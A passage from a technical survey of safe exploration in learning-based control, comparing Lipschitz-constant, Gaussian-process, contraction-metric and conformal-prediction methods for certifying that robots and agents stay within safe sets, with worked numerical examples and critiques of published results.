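As $L_x$ falls, the safe set grows smoothly, with no abrupt change at 3, below which the values are invalid. Values between 1.5 and 3 happen to do no harm here, because the robot can return from anywhere short of 9. At 1.4, the safe set would include mud that the robot can never leave. All of these values are consistent with the transitions on firm ground, so a designer who wanted a safe set reaching 8 would have to lower $L_x$ to 1.6 and would see no warning that it was invalid.

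The pendulum experiment may be a real case of the same mistake. The feasible zone grew with $L = 3$ but not with $L = 4$, so a designer following the advice would have stopped at 3. According to the printed equation, both values are too low. Growth of the zone is a poor reason to stop lowering $L$, because lowering $L$ never shrinks the zone, whether or not the constant is still valid.

The advice makes more sense if the designer has a floor for $L$ from some other source, such as a worst case over physical parameters. But then there is little reason to approach the floor gradually, since the smallest justifiable value allows at least as much exploration as any larger one. Lowering $L$ gradually does have a modest advantage if the slope rises steadily towards the danger, because an agent whose zone grows in small stages may observe the rise in time for the designer to stop.

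### Slope bounds against norm bounds

Researchers in safe Bayesian optimization disagree about whether to ask the designer for a Lipschitz constant. They want to find the input that maximizes an unknown function $g$ without ever trying an input where $g$ is below a threshold $c$. SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm, takes its margins of error from a Gaussian process. For these margins to be valid, the designer has to supply a bound $B$ on the norm of $g$ in the function space associated with the process. This norm grows with the size and wiggliness of $g$.

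*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) proposes an alternative called LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. It needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a bound $E$ on the measurement noise. A measurement $y$ at $x$ gives the lower bound $y - E$, so by the same test as in SafeMDP, another input $x'$ is safe if

$$y - E - L\,d(x, x') \ge c.$$

With $y = 1$, $E = 0.2$, $L = 2$ and $c = 0$, one measurement certifies everything within a distance of 0.4. The paper argues that a designer can interpret the two assumptions directly, because $L$ limits a slope and $E$ limits the size of an error. The noise bound $E$ can also vary over time or between inputs.

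LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose what to try next, but not to decide what is safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* explains that the designer can therefore tune the width of the margins for performance without affecting safety. The same paper notes that SafeOpt already assumes a Lipschitz constant, which it uses to extend its margins to new inputs. A designer who switches to LoSBO thus no longer has to assume the norm bound, and the only new assumption is the noise bound. In tests on synthetic functions, LoSBO performed well against other SafeOpt-type algorithms.

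The mathematics supports the view that the norm bound asks for more. In these function spaces,

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le B\,\sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')},$$

where $k$ is the kernel, the function that tells the Gaussian process how closely the values at two inputs are related. For the common squared-exponential kernel with unit variance and length scale $\lambda$, the square root is at most $d(x,x')/\lambda$. So anyone who can justify $B$ can also justify the Lipschitz constant $B/\lambda$. The reverse is false. The function $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its norm for this kernel is infinite because of the kink at zero.

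The stronger assumption lets the margins shrink faster. A Gaussian process can average out noise over repeated measurements, and it can handle normally distributed noise, for which no bound $E$ exists. With LoSBO, repeating a measurement helps only if a new reading is higher than the earlier ones. LoSBO's safe set could therefore be much smaller when the slope bound is loose and measurements are scarce.

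Data alone cannot determine either number. The smallest norm that fits the observations is a lower bound on the true norm, just as $\hat L$ is a lower bound on $L_f$, and a narrow bump between the samples can make either bound arbitrarily far too low. The choice therefore depends on what the designer knows from other sources. An engineer may well know how fast a motor's output can change with its input voltage, but is much less likely to know the function-space norm of the map from voltage to output.

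## Trusting a learned model only where its error is bounded

The methods so far apply the Lipschitz constant to the dynamics themselves, so a robot learns little about actions that are far from any it has tried. Knuth and colleagues apply it to the error of a model instead. They fit a neural network $g$ to recorded transitions, bound how quickly its error can change, and let the robot plan only where the resulting error bound holds. In that region, the robot can plan long movements through states it has never visited. The method uses an existing dataset and does not explore, so it does not address how to collect the data safely.

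### Why the error has a smaller constant

For a state-action pair $z = (x,u)$, the model error is $e(z) = f(z) - g(z)$, and $L_e$ is its smallest Lipschitz constant. Unlike $L_f$, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics $f$, $L_e$ doesn't have to account for variation in $f$ that the model $g$ captures.

The simulated quadrotor of Knuth and colleagues shows the difference. Its state consists of a position and three angles. Its action is a set of six velocities, which it holds for 0.1 seconds, so

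$$f(x,u) = x + 0.1\,M(x)\,u,$$

where the matrix $M(x)$ depends on the angles. If the velocities are zero, the quadrotor stays where it is. Two states one unit apart then lead to next states one unit apart, so $L_f$ is at least 1. The model contains the same term $x$, which cancels in the error, and the estimate of $L_e$ is only 0.216.

Suppose the nearest training pair is 0.3 away and the model's prediction there was off by 0.01. With $L_f = 1$, the next state lies within 0.3 of the next state recorded in that pair. With $L_e = 0.216$, it lies within $0.216 \times 0.3 + 0.01 \approx 0.075$ of the model's prediction. The second bound gives a ball with a quarter of the radius and, because the state has six dimensions, about one four-thousandth of the volume.

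The neural network contributes little to making the constant smaller. According to the printed equations, a model that always predicted no movement would have an $L_e$ of about 0.25. The network mainly makes the errors themselves small. The no-movement model would have an error of about 0.24 when all six velocities are 1, the largest value in the training data.

A model's error can be small everywhere and still have a large Lipschitz constant. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(100z)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1. A network that fits the data closely but wiggles between training points can even have an $L_e$ larger than $L_f$.

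### From training points to a trusted domain

If the model's error at a training pair $\bar z$ is known, the triangle inequality limits the error at any other pair $z$:

$$\|e(z)\| \le \|e(z) - e(\bar z)\| + \|e(\bar z)\| \le L_e\,\|z - \bar z\| + \|e(\bar z)\|.$$

Knuth and colleagues want a single bound for a whole region $D$, which they call the trusted domain. Let $e_T$ be the largest error at any training pair in $D$, and $b_T$ the largest distance from any pair in $D$ to its nearest training pair. Then the error is nowhere in $D$ larger than

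$$\varepsilon = L_e\, b_T + e_T.$$

In the one-dimensional example, $L_e = 0.192$, $b_T = 0.363$ and $e_T = 0.116$, which gives $\varepsilon = 0.186$. For every pair in $D$, the bound reduces the outcome set to a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the model's prediction.

To construct $D$, they drop the training pairs where the model did worst and draw a ball of radius $r$ around each of the others. The radius has to exceed $\varepsilon$, because the robot may end up as far as $\varepsilon$ from its planned state and must still be inside $D$. But $\varepsilon$ also grows with $r$, since larger balls contain pairs further from the data. No pair in $D$ is more than $r$ from a training pair, so $\varepsilon \le L_e r + e_T$, and $r$ is certain to exceed $\varepsilon$ if

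$$r > \frac{e_T}{1 - L_e}.$$

This requires $L_e < 1$. With $e_T = 0.05$, a radius of 0.064 is enough if $L_e = 0.216$, but a radius of 0.5 is needed if $L_e = 0.9$.

Because $L_e$ also depends on $D$, an iterative procedure finds the radius $r$. It starts with a small $r$, estimates $L_e$ from separate samples in $D$ using the reverse Weibull fit, and calculates $\varepsilon$. If $L_e$ is 1 or more, the procedure fails. Otherwise, it stops if $r$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. If $r$ does not, the procedure sets $r$ slightly above $\varepsilon$ and repeats the estimate and calculation.

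The samples come from all of $D$, including the outer parts of the balls, so the estimate doesn't require extrapolation, as it would for an agent exploring from inside its safe set. But it does require a lot of data from actions already tried throughout the domain. The quadrotor's state-action pairs have twelve dimensions, so the nine million training pairs are equivalent to a grid with fewer than four points along each axis.

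### Which steps the planner rejects

The planner grows a tree of states from the starting point. It picks a random target, goes to the nearest state $x$ already in the tree, tries random actions $u$ from there and predicts the next state $x' = g(x,u)$. It excludes a step in any of three cases:

1. The pair $(x,u)$ is more than $r - \varepsilon$ from every training pair that was kept. A pair closer than this has the whole ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it inside $D$. The planner also requires some action to exist that would keep $x'$ close enough to the data, and checks the actual next action when it extends the tree from $x'$.
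2. An obstacle comes within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$.
3. The robot might not be able to correct a deviation of up to $\varepsilon$ in one step.

When the tree reaches the goal, the planner also checks whether the robot could hold its position there by correcting itself at every step. If so, the robot can remain near the goal indefinitely, as required by the definition of safety in which the constraints must hold forever.

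The obstacle check is exact for the quadrotor, which the planner encloses in a sphere. For the arm, the combinations of joint angles that would cause a collision are hard to work out, so the planner tests a random sample of the configurations within $\varepsilon$ and can miss one that collides.

### Returning to the plan in one step

A plan is a sequence of states $x_k$ and actions $u_k$ with $x_{k+1} = g(x_k, u_k)$. Because the model is imperfect, the robot arrives at some other state $\tilde x_k$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x_k$. If it took the planned action anyway, it would carry this deviation into the next step and add a new one. It therefore looks for a corrected action $\tilde u_k$ that satisfies

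$$g(\tilde x_k, \tilde u_k) = x_{k+1}.$$

According to the model, this action returns the robot exactly to the plan. The model can be wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, so the true next state is within $\varepsilon$ of $x_{k+1}$. The same argument applies at each later step, so errors do not accumulate, and the robot stays within $\varepsilon$ of the plan however long the plan is.

To make the corrected action easy to calculate, Knuth and colleagues give the model the form $g(x,u) = g_0(x) + g_1(x)\,u$. The condition is then a set of linear equations,

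$$g_1(\tilde x_k)\,\tilde u_k = x_{k+1} - g_0(\tilde x_k),$$

with one equation for each state variable and one unknown for each control, meaning each component of the action. If there are fewer controls than state variables, most deviations have no solution. A car has two controls, speed and steering, but three state variables, two for its position and one for its heading. If it is 10 centimetres to the left of its plan, it cannot slide back sideways. The simulated quadrotor meets the condition only because it can choose its velocity in every direction, which a real quadrotor with four rotors cannot.

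The planner doesn't know $\tilde x_k$ in advance, so it needs a correction to exist for every state within $\varepsilon$ of $x_k$. It uses the Lipschitz constants of $g_0$ and $g_1$, here $L_0$ and $L_1$, to limit how much the equations can change across that ball. A standard result on linear equations then shows that the corrected action differs from the planned one by at most

$$u_{\text{pert}} = \frac{\|g_1^+\|\,\big(L_1 \varepsilon\,\|u_k\| + L_0\,\varepsilon\big)}{1 - \|g_1^+\|\,L_1\varepsilon},$$

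where $g_1^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $g_1(x_k)$, which converts a desired movement into the action that produces it. The planner rejects the step if the denominator is zero or negative, or if a change of $u_{\text{pert}}$ could exceed the robot's limits.

The printed numbers do not fit this check. At a velocity of 1, the quadrotor moves 0.1 in one step, but $\varepsilon$ is 0.134, so the formula gives a $u_{\text{pert}}$ of at least about 1.34. If each velocity has to stay between $-1$ and 1, as in the training data, no planned action leaves room for $u_{\text{pert}}$, and the planner would reject every step. The same problem arises in a two-dimensional test system for which the paper states these limits. The code must have used wider limits or a looser check.

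The proof has a related gap. The domain check allows for the state to be off by $\varepsilon$ but not for the change in the action, so the corrected pair could lie outside $D$, where the error may be larger than $\varepsilon$.

### The quadrotor and the arm

The baseline was the same type of planner without the domain and feedback checks. On the quadrotor, Knuth and colleagues also ran the baseline with a model trained on all the data and counted whichever result was better, which gave the baseline an advantage.

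| | Quadrotor | Arm, no obstacles | Arm, with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training transitions | 9,000,000 | 2,475 | 15,266 |
| Transitions for estimating $L_e$ | 1,000,000 | 275 | 1,696 |
| Estimated $L_e$, with margin | 0.216 | 0.088 | 0.166 |
| Error bound $\varepsilon$ | 0.134 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Plans | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| Average largest deviation | 0.003 | 0.010 | not given |
| Worst deviation | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.107 |
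| Worst deviation, baseline | 153 | 1.27 | not given |

(For the quadrotor's worst deviation, the paper's text gives 0.011 and its table 0.008.)

The quadrotor also flew 500 plans past obstacles without a collision, and the seven-joint Kuka arm completed all 20 plans for moving from below a table to above it. Both robots collided when they followed a baseline plan. The bound was very loose for the quadrotor, whose worst deviation was less than a tenth of $\varepsilon$. It was much tighter for the arm among obstacles, whose deviation came within 4% of the bound.

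The baseline's failures show why the robot has to stay in the trusted domain. On the quadrotor, the baseline's largest deviation averaged 4.3 without feedback and 10.6 with it, because the corrections relied on a model that was badly wrong so far from the data. Inside the domain, the robot sometimes also needs feedback. On the two-dimensional test system, the largest deviation for plans inside $D$ averaged 0.10 with feedback and 12.8 without it.

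### What the 93% covers

Knuth and colleagues want each estimated constant to be high enough with probability 0.975. The guarantee needs three constants, $L_e$, $L_0$ and $L_1$, so it holds with probability at least $0.975^3$, or about 93%. For the quadrotor and the arm, $g_0(x) = x$, so $L_0$ is exactly 1. Only $L_e$ and $L_1$ then need to be estimated, which raises the probability to at least $0.975^2$, or about 95%.

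The 93% is the probability that the estimates are valid, not the probability that a particular flight is safe. If the estimates are valid and the other assumptions hold, every plan that passes the checks is safe, so the probability does not fall as the robot makes more plans or longer ones. If $L_e$ is too low, none of the plans is guaranteed to be safe, although most may still succeed. The 500 flights without a collision are therefore weak evidence about whether 93% is right, since they all used the same estimate. Testing the figure would require many new datasets and a new estimate from each.

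The 93% does not include some sources of error. The Weibull fit needs large batches of independent samples, but the arm's data were not independent because they came from an expert's continuous movements and small variations on them. In the first arm experiment, the 275 transitions reserved for the estimate make only 137 pairs if none is used twice, which is very few to divide into batches. The search for a radius can also bias the result, because it stops as soon as $\varepsilon$ is small enough, so it is more likely to stop when the estimate of $L_e$ is too low. The 93% also does not cover noise or a collision that the arm's random check missed.

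### Robots with too few controls

*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) removed the requirement of at least as many controls as state variables. Its controller returns the robot to its plan gradually, so a car that has drifted to the left can steer back over the next few metres. The controller uses a contraction metric, a measure of distance between states under which the robot's distance from the plan shrinks at a steady rate $\lambda$ if the model is exact. Model error pushes the robot away from the plan while the controller pulls it back, and Chou, Ozay and Berenson use the balance between the two to calculate a tube around the plan that contains the true path.

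They also replace the single $\varepsilon$ with the bound from the most informative training pair at each point of the plan. This makes the tube narrower where the model is accurate, which steers the planner towards those regions. Their domain check allows for changes in the action as well as the state, which closes the gap in the earlier proof.

However, the model error can grow as the robot moves away from the plan. Allowing for this reduces the rate of return to

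$$\lambda - L_e \sqrt{\frac{m_{\max}}{m_{\min}}}\,(1 + \delta_u),$$

where $m_{\max}$ and $m_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the metric and $\delta_u$ limits the size of the correction per unit of deviation. For their quadrotor, which has six state variables and two controls, $\lambda$ is 0.09 and the printed constants put the second term at $0.007 \times 7.26 \times 2.96 = 0.15$. The result is negative, so the calculated tube keeps widening and a long enough plan will fail the checks. With the one-step law, the tube never becomes wider than $\varepsilon$.

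Chou and colleagues compared their planner with four simpler versions on a car, this quadrotor and a simulated rope with 22 state variables and two controls. They counted the trials in which the robot left its calculated tube:

| Error bound | Stays in $D$? | Car (50 trials) | Quadrotor (65) | Rope (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound (their method) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error | yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |
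| Largest training error | yes | 0, but 19 had no plan | no plan found | 6 |
| Largest training error | no | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Lipschitz bound | no | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The last row used the same bound as the first and failed in almost every trial, because an $L_e$ estimated inside $D$ was too small outside it. Using the largest training error everywhere instead of the Lipschitz bound was too cautious for the quadrotor to find any plan and still too low for the rope. The method has to estimate five quantities instead of three, which lowers the overall probability to $0.975^5$, or 88%.

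Both methods need noiseless data. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, ran the earlier estimate on noisy data from three robots and got an infinite constant each time. They instead train a second network to predict the largest error at each pair, and use extreme value theory to estimate how far the true error could exceed that prediction. A real wheeled Jackal robot completed 24 runs with this method without hitting a barrel, but when the planner ignored the width of the tube, 40% of runs ended in a collision.

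### Beyond the trusted domain

A robot with little data may have to leave the trusted domain for a while. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) allows this by replacing the Lipschitz bound with conformal prediction, which sets the error bound at a high quantile of the errors in a calibration dataset. The method gives each calibration point a weight $\rho^{d}$, where $d$ is its distance from the new pair and $\rho$ is at most 1, so nearby errors count for more. It also gives a weight of 1 to an infinite error. If the bound must hold with 95% probability, it becomes infinite when the weights of the calibration points add up to less than 19. With $\rho = 0.5$, the weights of a thousand points at a distance of 6 add up to 15.6, so the bound is infinite.

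The designer's choice of $\rho$ thus plays much the same role as a Lipschitz constant. The guarantee also holds with lower probability if the errors at the new pair follow a different distribution from those in the data, and one cannot tell from the data how much lower. Failure probabilities add up over the steps of a plan and over repeated planning, so the guarantee weakens with time, unlike the 93% guarantee from Knuth and colleagues.

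In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) apply conformal prediction to whole planning problems. For each of 100 random problems, they run ten plans on the true system and record the largest deviation from the model's prediction. A quantile of these distances becomes the safety margin around obstacles. The probability is an average over future problems, so at 90%, up to one new problem in ten may end in failure. In their quadrotor simulation, every plan succeeded at that setting, compared with about 55% of plans that ignored model error. But calibration requires running plans that ignore model error on the true system, so it would be poorly suited to a robot that must never crash.

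In *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the Lipschitz bound on the model error but require the designer to justify it independently of the data. They prove that if a plan passes through a region with no data and nothing limits the error there, a certifier can always be right only by refusing to certify the plan or returning an infinitely wide tube. Their algorithm, ForeReach, first checks whether any two observations contradict the supplied bound and stops if they do.

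Unlike the formula for $\varepsilon$, ForeReach also accounts for whether the model's prediction was too high or too low in each state variable, so a consistent error near the new pair shifts the outcome set instead of enlarging it. It checks a fixed sequence of actions executed without feedback, such as the short bursts of movement that some learned robot controllers produce. It certifies the sequence only if the whole tube stays clear of obstacles and inside the region where the supplied bound applies.

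## Gaussian-process models with high-probability guarantees

Knuth and colleagues used one error bound for their whole trusted domain, so it had to cover the state-action pair with the largest error. A Gaussian process gives each pair its own bound, which is narrow near the data and wide far from it. SafeMDP used a Gaussian process to learn a safety score when the agent already knew the dynamics. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses one to learn the dynamics, and checks the agent's behaviour one step at a time. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) plans many steps ahead. Both methods use Lipschitz constants, but only the first needs them to keep the agent safe while it explores.

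### How the band narrows

Suppose the agent has $n$ measurements $y_n$ of $f$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For a state-action pair $z$, a Gaussian process with kernel $k$ gives the prediction and standard deviation

$$\mu_n(z) = k_n(z)^{\top}(K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_n, \qquad \sigma_n(z) = \sqrt{k(z,z) - k_n(z)^{\top}(K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_n(z)},$$

where $K_n$ holds the kernel values between the measured pairs and $k_n(z)$ those between $z$ and each measured pair. Each state variable gets its own Gaussian process. The confidence band contains all values within $\beta_n\sigma_n(z)$ of the prediction, for some factor $\beta_n$.

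The standard deviation depends on where the agent has measured, not on the values it found. For a function of one variable with the squared-exponential kernel $k(z,z') = e^{-(z-z')^2/2}$ and noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 1 everywhere before any measurements. One measurement at $z=0$ reduces it to 0.10 at that point and to 0.48 at $z=0.5$. Another 99 measurements at $z=0$ reduce it to 0.01 there but only to 0.47 at $z=0.5$. If the agent had instead made its second measurement at $z=1$, the standard deviation at $z=0.5$ would have fallen to 0.19.

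The candidate models are the functions that lie inside every band so far, at every pair:

$$\mathcal F_n = \big\{ f : |f(z) - \mu_{m}(z)| \le \beta_{m}\,\sigma_{m}(z) \ \text{ for all } z \text{ and all } m \le n \big\}.$$

Pruning is permanent here too, because a new measurement can never bring back a removed candidate. At any pair, the outcome set is the interval where all the bands overlap, or a box if there are several state variables. If noise disturbs the dynamics as well as the measurements, the agent has to widen the outcome set by the largest possible disturbance.

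### The norm bound behind the band

The band is only useful if it contains the true dynamics. Both methods guarantee this by assuming a known bound $B$ on the norm of the unknown function in the kernel's function space. LoSBO was designed to avoid this assumption. Berkenkamp and colleagues apply this bound only to the error of a prior model, so $B$ can be smaller, just as the Lipschitz constant of a model's error can be smaller than that of the dynamics. The noise must also be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

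Prajapat and colleagues then use the factor

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{\ln\det(I + \sigma^{-2}K_n) + 2\ln(q/\delta)},$$

where $q$ is the number of state variables. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics lie inside all the bands at once, at every pair and after every measurement. The chance of failure therefore doesn't add up as the agent takes more steps. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a similar factor, with the determinant replaced by the information capacity $\gamma_n$, the most information that the measurements could provide about the function. For common kernels $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than the number of measurements, so the band keeps narrowing although $\beta_n$ rises.

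In the example above, with $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the half-width of the band at $z = 0$ is 3.45 before any data, 0.42 after one measurement and 0.05 after 100. The formula is cautious. With this kernel, a function whose norm is at most 1 can't exceed 1 anywhere, so the band before any data is more than three times as wide as the norm bound alone would justify.

The norm bound pays off when measurements are close together. Without noise, the true value is never further than $B\sigma_n(z)$ from the prediction. For measurements at distance $r$ on either side of $z$, this comes to

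$$B\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\cosh r^2}} \approx 0.7\,B\,r^2 \quad\text{for small } r.$$

With $B=1$, the same function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which by itself only guarantees an error of at most $r$. At $r = 0.5$, the Gaussian-process limit is 0.17 and the Lipschitz limit is 0.5. At $r = 0.25$, they are 0.04 and 0.25. Halving the spacing halves the Lipschitz limit but divides the Gaussian-process limit by about four, because the kernel rules out sharp bends as well as steep slopes.

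### An energy-like function that must fall at every step

Berkenkamp and colleagues want to find a policy $\pi$ that brings a system to a goal state, which they place at the origin, and to collect data without losing control of the system. They use a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. For a pendulum with friction whose goal state is hanging at rest, the total energy is a natural choice.

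Let $V(c)$ be the set of states with $v(x) \le c$. If the policy lowers $v$ from every state in $V(c)$ except the origin, a system that starts in $V(c)$ stays there and approaches the origin. $V(c)$ is then part of the policy's region of attraction, the set of states from which the policy reaches the goal, so the agent can use it as its safe set.

The designer has to supply $v$. In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues use the policy's expected total cost from $x$ onwards, which falls as the agent incurs each step's cost. A poor choice of $v$ makes the certified set smaller but not unsafe, because the method checks directly whether $v$ falls.

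For this check, the agent uses the highest value that $v$ could take at the next state. If $v$ has Lipschitz constant $L_v$, an error of $\beta_n\sigma_n$ in the predicted state can change $v$ by at most $L_v\beta_n\sigma_n$, so the upper bound is

$$\bar v_n(x,u) = v\big(\mu_n(x,u)\big) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,u).$$

The agent keeps the lowest bound it has calculated so far for each pair.

### Extending the check between grid points

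A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the method uses a grid on which every state is within distance $\tau$ of a grid point. At each grid point in $V(c)$, it requires

$$\bar v_n\big(x,\pi(x)\big) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau, \qquad L_{\Delta v} = L_v L_f (1 + L_\pi) + L_v,$$

where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in all the variables.

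Moving a distance $\tau$ from a grid point changes the policy's action by at most $L_\pi\tau$, so the state-action pair moves by at most $(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The next state then moves by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$, which changes $v$ there by at most $L_vL_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The value of $v$ at the starting state also changes, by at most $L_v\tau$. The margin is the sum of these two bounds on the change in $v$. If $v$ falls by more than this margin at every grid point, it also falls everywhere in between.

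A one-dimensional system shows the size of the margin. Let $f(x,u) = 1.2x + u$, so that the state drifts away from the origin if the agent does nothing, and let the policy be $\pi(x) = -0.4x$, which moves each state $x$ to $0.8x$. With $v(x) = x^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1, the constants are $L_v = 2$, $L_f = 1.2$ and $L_\pi = 0.4$, so $L_{\Delta v} = 5.36$. If the grid points are 0.02 apart, $\tau$ is 0.01 and the margin is 0.054.

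At $x = 0.5$, where $v$ is 0.25, the upper bound on $v$ at the next state has to be below 0.196. The true next state is 0.4, where $v$ is 0.16. If the prediction is right and the band's half-width is 0.03, the upper bound is $0.16 + 2\times 0.03 = 0.22$ and the check fails. The check passes once additional data reduce the half-width below 0.018.

The check can't pass near the origin, however much the agent learns. Even if the agent knew $f$ exactly, the fall of $0.36x^2$ would exceed the margin only for $|x| > 0.39$. A grid ten times finer reduces this limit to 0.12 but needs ten times as many points, or a hundred times as many with two state variables. Berkenkamp and colleagues get around this by assuming an initial policy already known to work in a small region around the origin and treating the pairs in that region as having passed.

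Safety depends on $L_f$ here, but much less than in the methods that use Lipschitz balls. This check applies the constant only over the distance to the nearest grid point, rather than over the whole distance from a tried pair to an untried one. If the true $L_f$ in the example were 2.2 instead of 1.2, the margin would be too small by 0.028, and a finer grid would reduce the shortfall. The norm bound also implies a value for $L_f$ if the prior model's constant is known, so the theory doesn't need a separate assumption about $L_f$.

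### Which state-action pairs the agent may try

An exploratory action doesn't have to lower $v$. It only has to leave the system in the safe set, because the policy can bring it back from there. The agent may therefore try any pair in

$$S_n = \big\{ (x,u) : x \in V(c_n),\ \bar v_n(x,u) \le c_n \big\},$$

where $c_n$ is the largest level that passes the grid check. It excludes all other pairs. Suppose the agent in the example has certified all states up to 0.8 on either side, so that $c_n = 0.64$, and the band's half-width is 0.018. From $x = 0.5$ it may try $u = 0.1$, which moves it away from the origin to 0.7, because the upper bound is $0.49 + 0.036 = 0.526$. It may not try $u = 0.2$, which would take it to the edge at 0.8 and might take it beyond.

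Within $S_n$, the agent chooses the pair with the widest range of possible values for $v$ at the next state. It then updates the model, improves the policy and looks for a larger level set. The theorem assumes the norm bound and covers a version of the algorithm that uses Lipschitz constants to extend certificates from one grid pair to others. With probability at least $1-\delta$, three things hold at all times:

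- The certified set lies inside the policy's true region of attraction.
- No permitted experiment takes the system out of that region.
- After finitely many measurements, the agent may try at least every pair that it could have certified safely if it had known the value of $v$ at each next state to within $\epsilon$.

The last part assumes that the agent can reach any state in the safe set to experiment there, which Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice. The version they actually run takes its certificates directly from the Gaussian process. It loses the exploration guarantee but keeps the safety guarantee if the confidence band is valid.

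### The inverted pendulum

They tested this version on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The motor is too weak to recover once the pendulum leans past a certain angle. The prior model had the wrong mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and worked only near the upright position. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

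After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The new policy controlled the pendulum much better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. A steep policy raises $L_\pi$ and therefore the margin, which also created an incentive to keep the network smooth during training.

However, Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical factor too cautious and fixed $\beta_n$ at 2 in the experiment, which gave a narrower band than the theorem requires. They say the check then holds with high probability for each state separately, not for all states together. If the band contained the true value with 95% probability at each of 100 states, and the errors were independent, it would contain all 100 true values with less than 1% probability. Errors at neighbouring states are strongly related, so the real probability is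 higher, but nobody has calculated it for this pendulum.

### How errors grow over a plan

A Lyapunov function makes long predictions unnecessary, but its value has to decrease from every state in the safe set. To leave the safe set and return later, an agent has to predict several steps ahead, and its prediction errors can compound.

Suppose each one-step prediction is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, meaning the next state as a function of the current one when the policy chooses the action. After one step, the prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$. During the second step, this deviation can grow by a factor of $L$, and a new error of up to $\varepsilon$ comes on top. After $h$ steps the deviation is at most

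$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}).$$

| $L$ | Sum over 10 steps | Sum over 31 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 31 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 182 |
| 1.5 | 113 | 575,000 |

With $L = 1.5$, an error of one millimetre per step could therefore grow to 11 centimetres after 10 steps and to over half a kilometre after 31, the planning horizon in Prajapat and colleagues' experiments.

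These bounds are often far too pessimistic because they assume that every error grows as fast as possible at every step. The closed loop's constant may also be hard to calculate, and the usual substitute, $L_f(1+L_\pi)$, doesn't account for how the policy counteracts deviations. In the one-dimensional example, the substitute is $1.2 \times 1.4 = 1.68$, which gives a sum of 262 over 10 steps. The policy multiplies deviations by 0.8 per step, so the true sum is 4.5. If the agent fixed its 10 actions in advance, the factor would be 1.2 and the sum 26.

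Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid compounding errors by checking only one step ahead. Wherever the system lands within the safe set, the same check applies again from that state, so earlier prediction errors no longer matter. This requires a grid covering the whole safe set, and the grid's size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Prajapat and colleagues look many steps ahead, but they judge safety by running the candidate models forward instead of multiplying by $L$. If the policy corrects deviations under every candidate, the predicted range of states stays narrow.

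### Safe for every candidate, informative for one

Prajapat and colleagues consider an agent that is never reset to a starting state. The agent knows the constraints on its states and actions but not its dynamics, and bounded noise disturbs each step. It starts in a safe set where a known policy can keep it indefinitely. It must also be possible to steer each candidate model from any state in this set to any other within a limited number of steps.

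In each round, the agent looks for a policy for the next $H$ steps that respects the constraints throughout and ends in the safe set, whichever candidate model is true and whatever the noise. It rules out whole policies that don't meet these conditions.

Among the remaining policies, the agent looks for one that, under at least one candidate, would lead to a pair where the band is still at least $\epsilon_d$ wide. That optimistic candidate is probably wrong, so the agent may never get there, but it learns something either way. If the real path stays close to the predicted one, the agent reaches the neighbourhood of the uncertain pair and measures there. If the paths diverge, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the agent has collected data at that point.

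This argument needs a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the band was already narrower than a smaller threshold $\epsilon_c$ at every pair on the real path. Then the real and predicted paths can't have drifted far apart, and the band at the pair the agent was aiming for can't have been very wide either. The agent is therefore certain to learn something if it aims for pairs where the width is at least

$$\epsilon_d = \epsilon_c + L_w\,(\epsilon_c + \tilde\eta)\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^i,$$

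where $\tilde\eta$ is the largest possible noise and $L_w$ limits how quickly the width changes from one state to another. (The main text of the paper prints the sum with $L$ alone. The proof needs $L + L_w$, because the candidates in the band don't have to be Lipschitz themselves.)

### What the agent is sure to learn

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never violates a constraint and finishes exploring after a finite number of rounds. That number is at most the largest $n$ for which

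$$n \le \frac{C_1\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n}{\epsilon_c^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8H}{\ln(1 + H\sigma^{-2})}.$$

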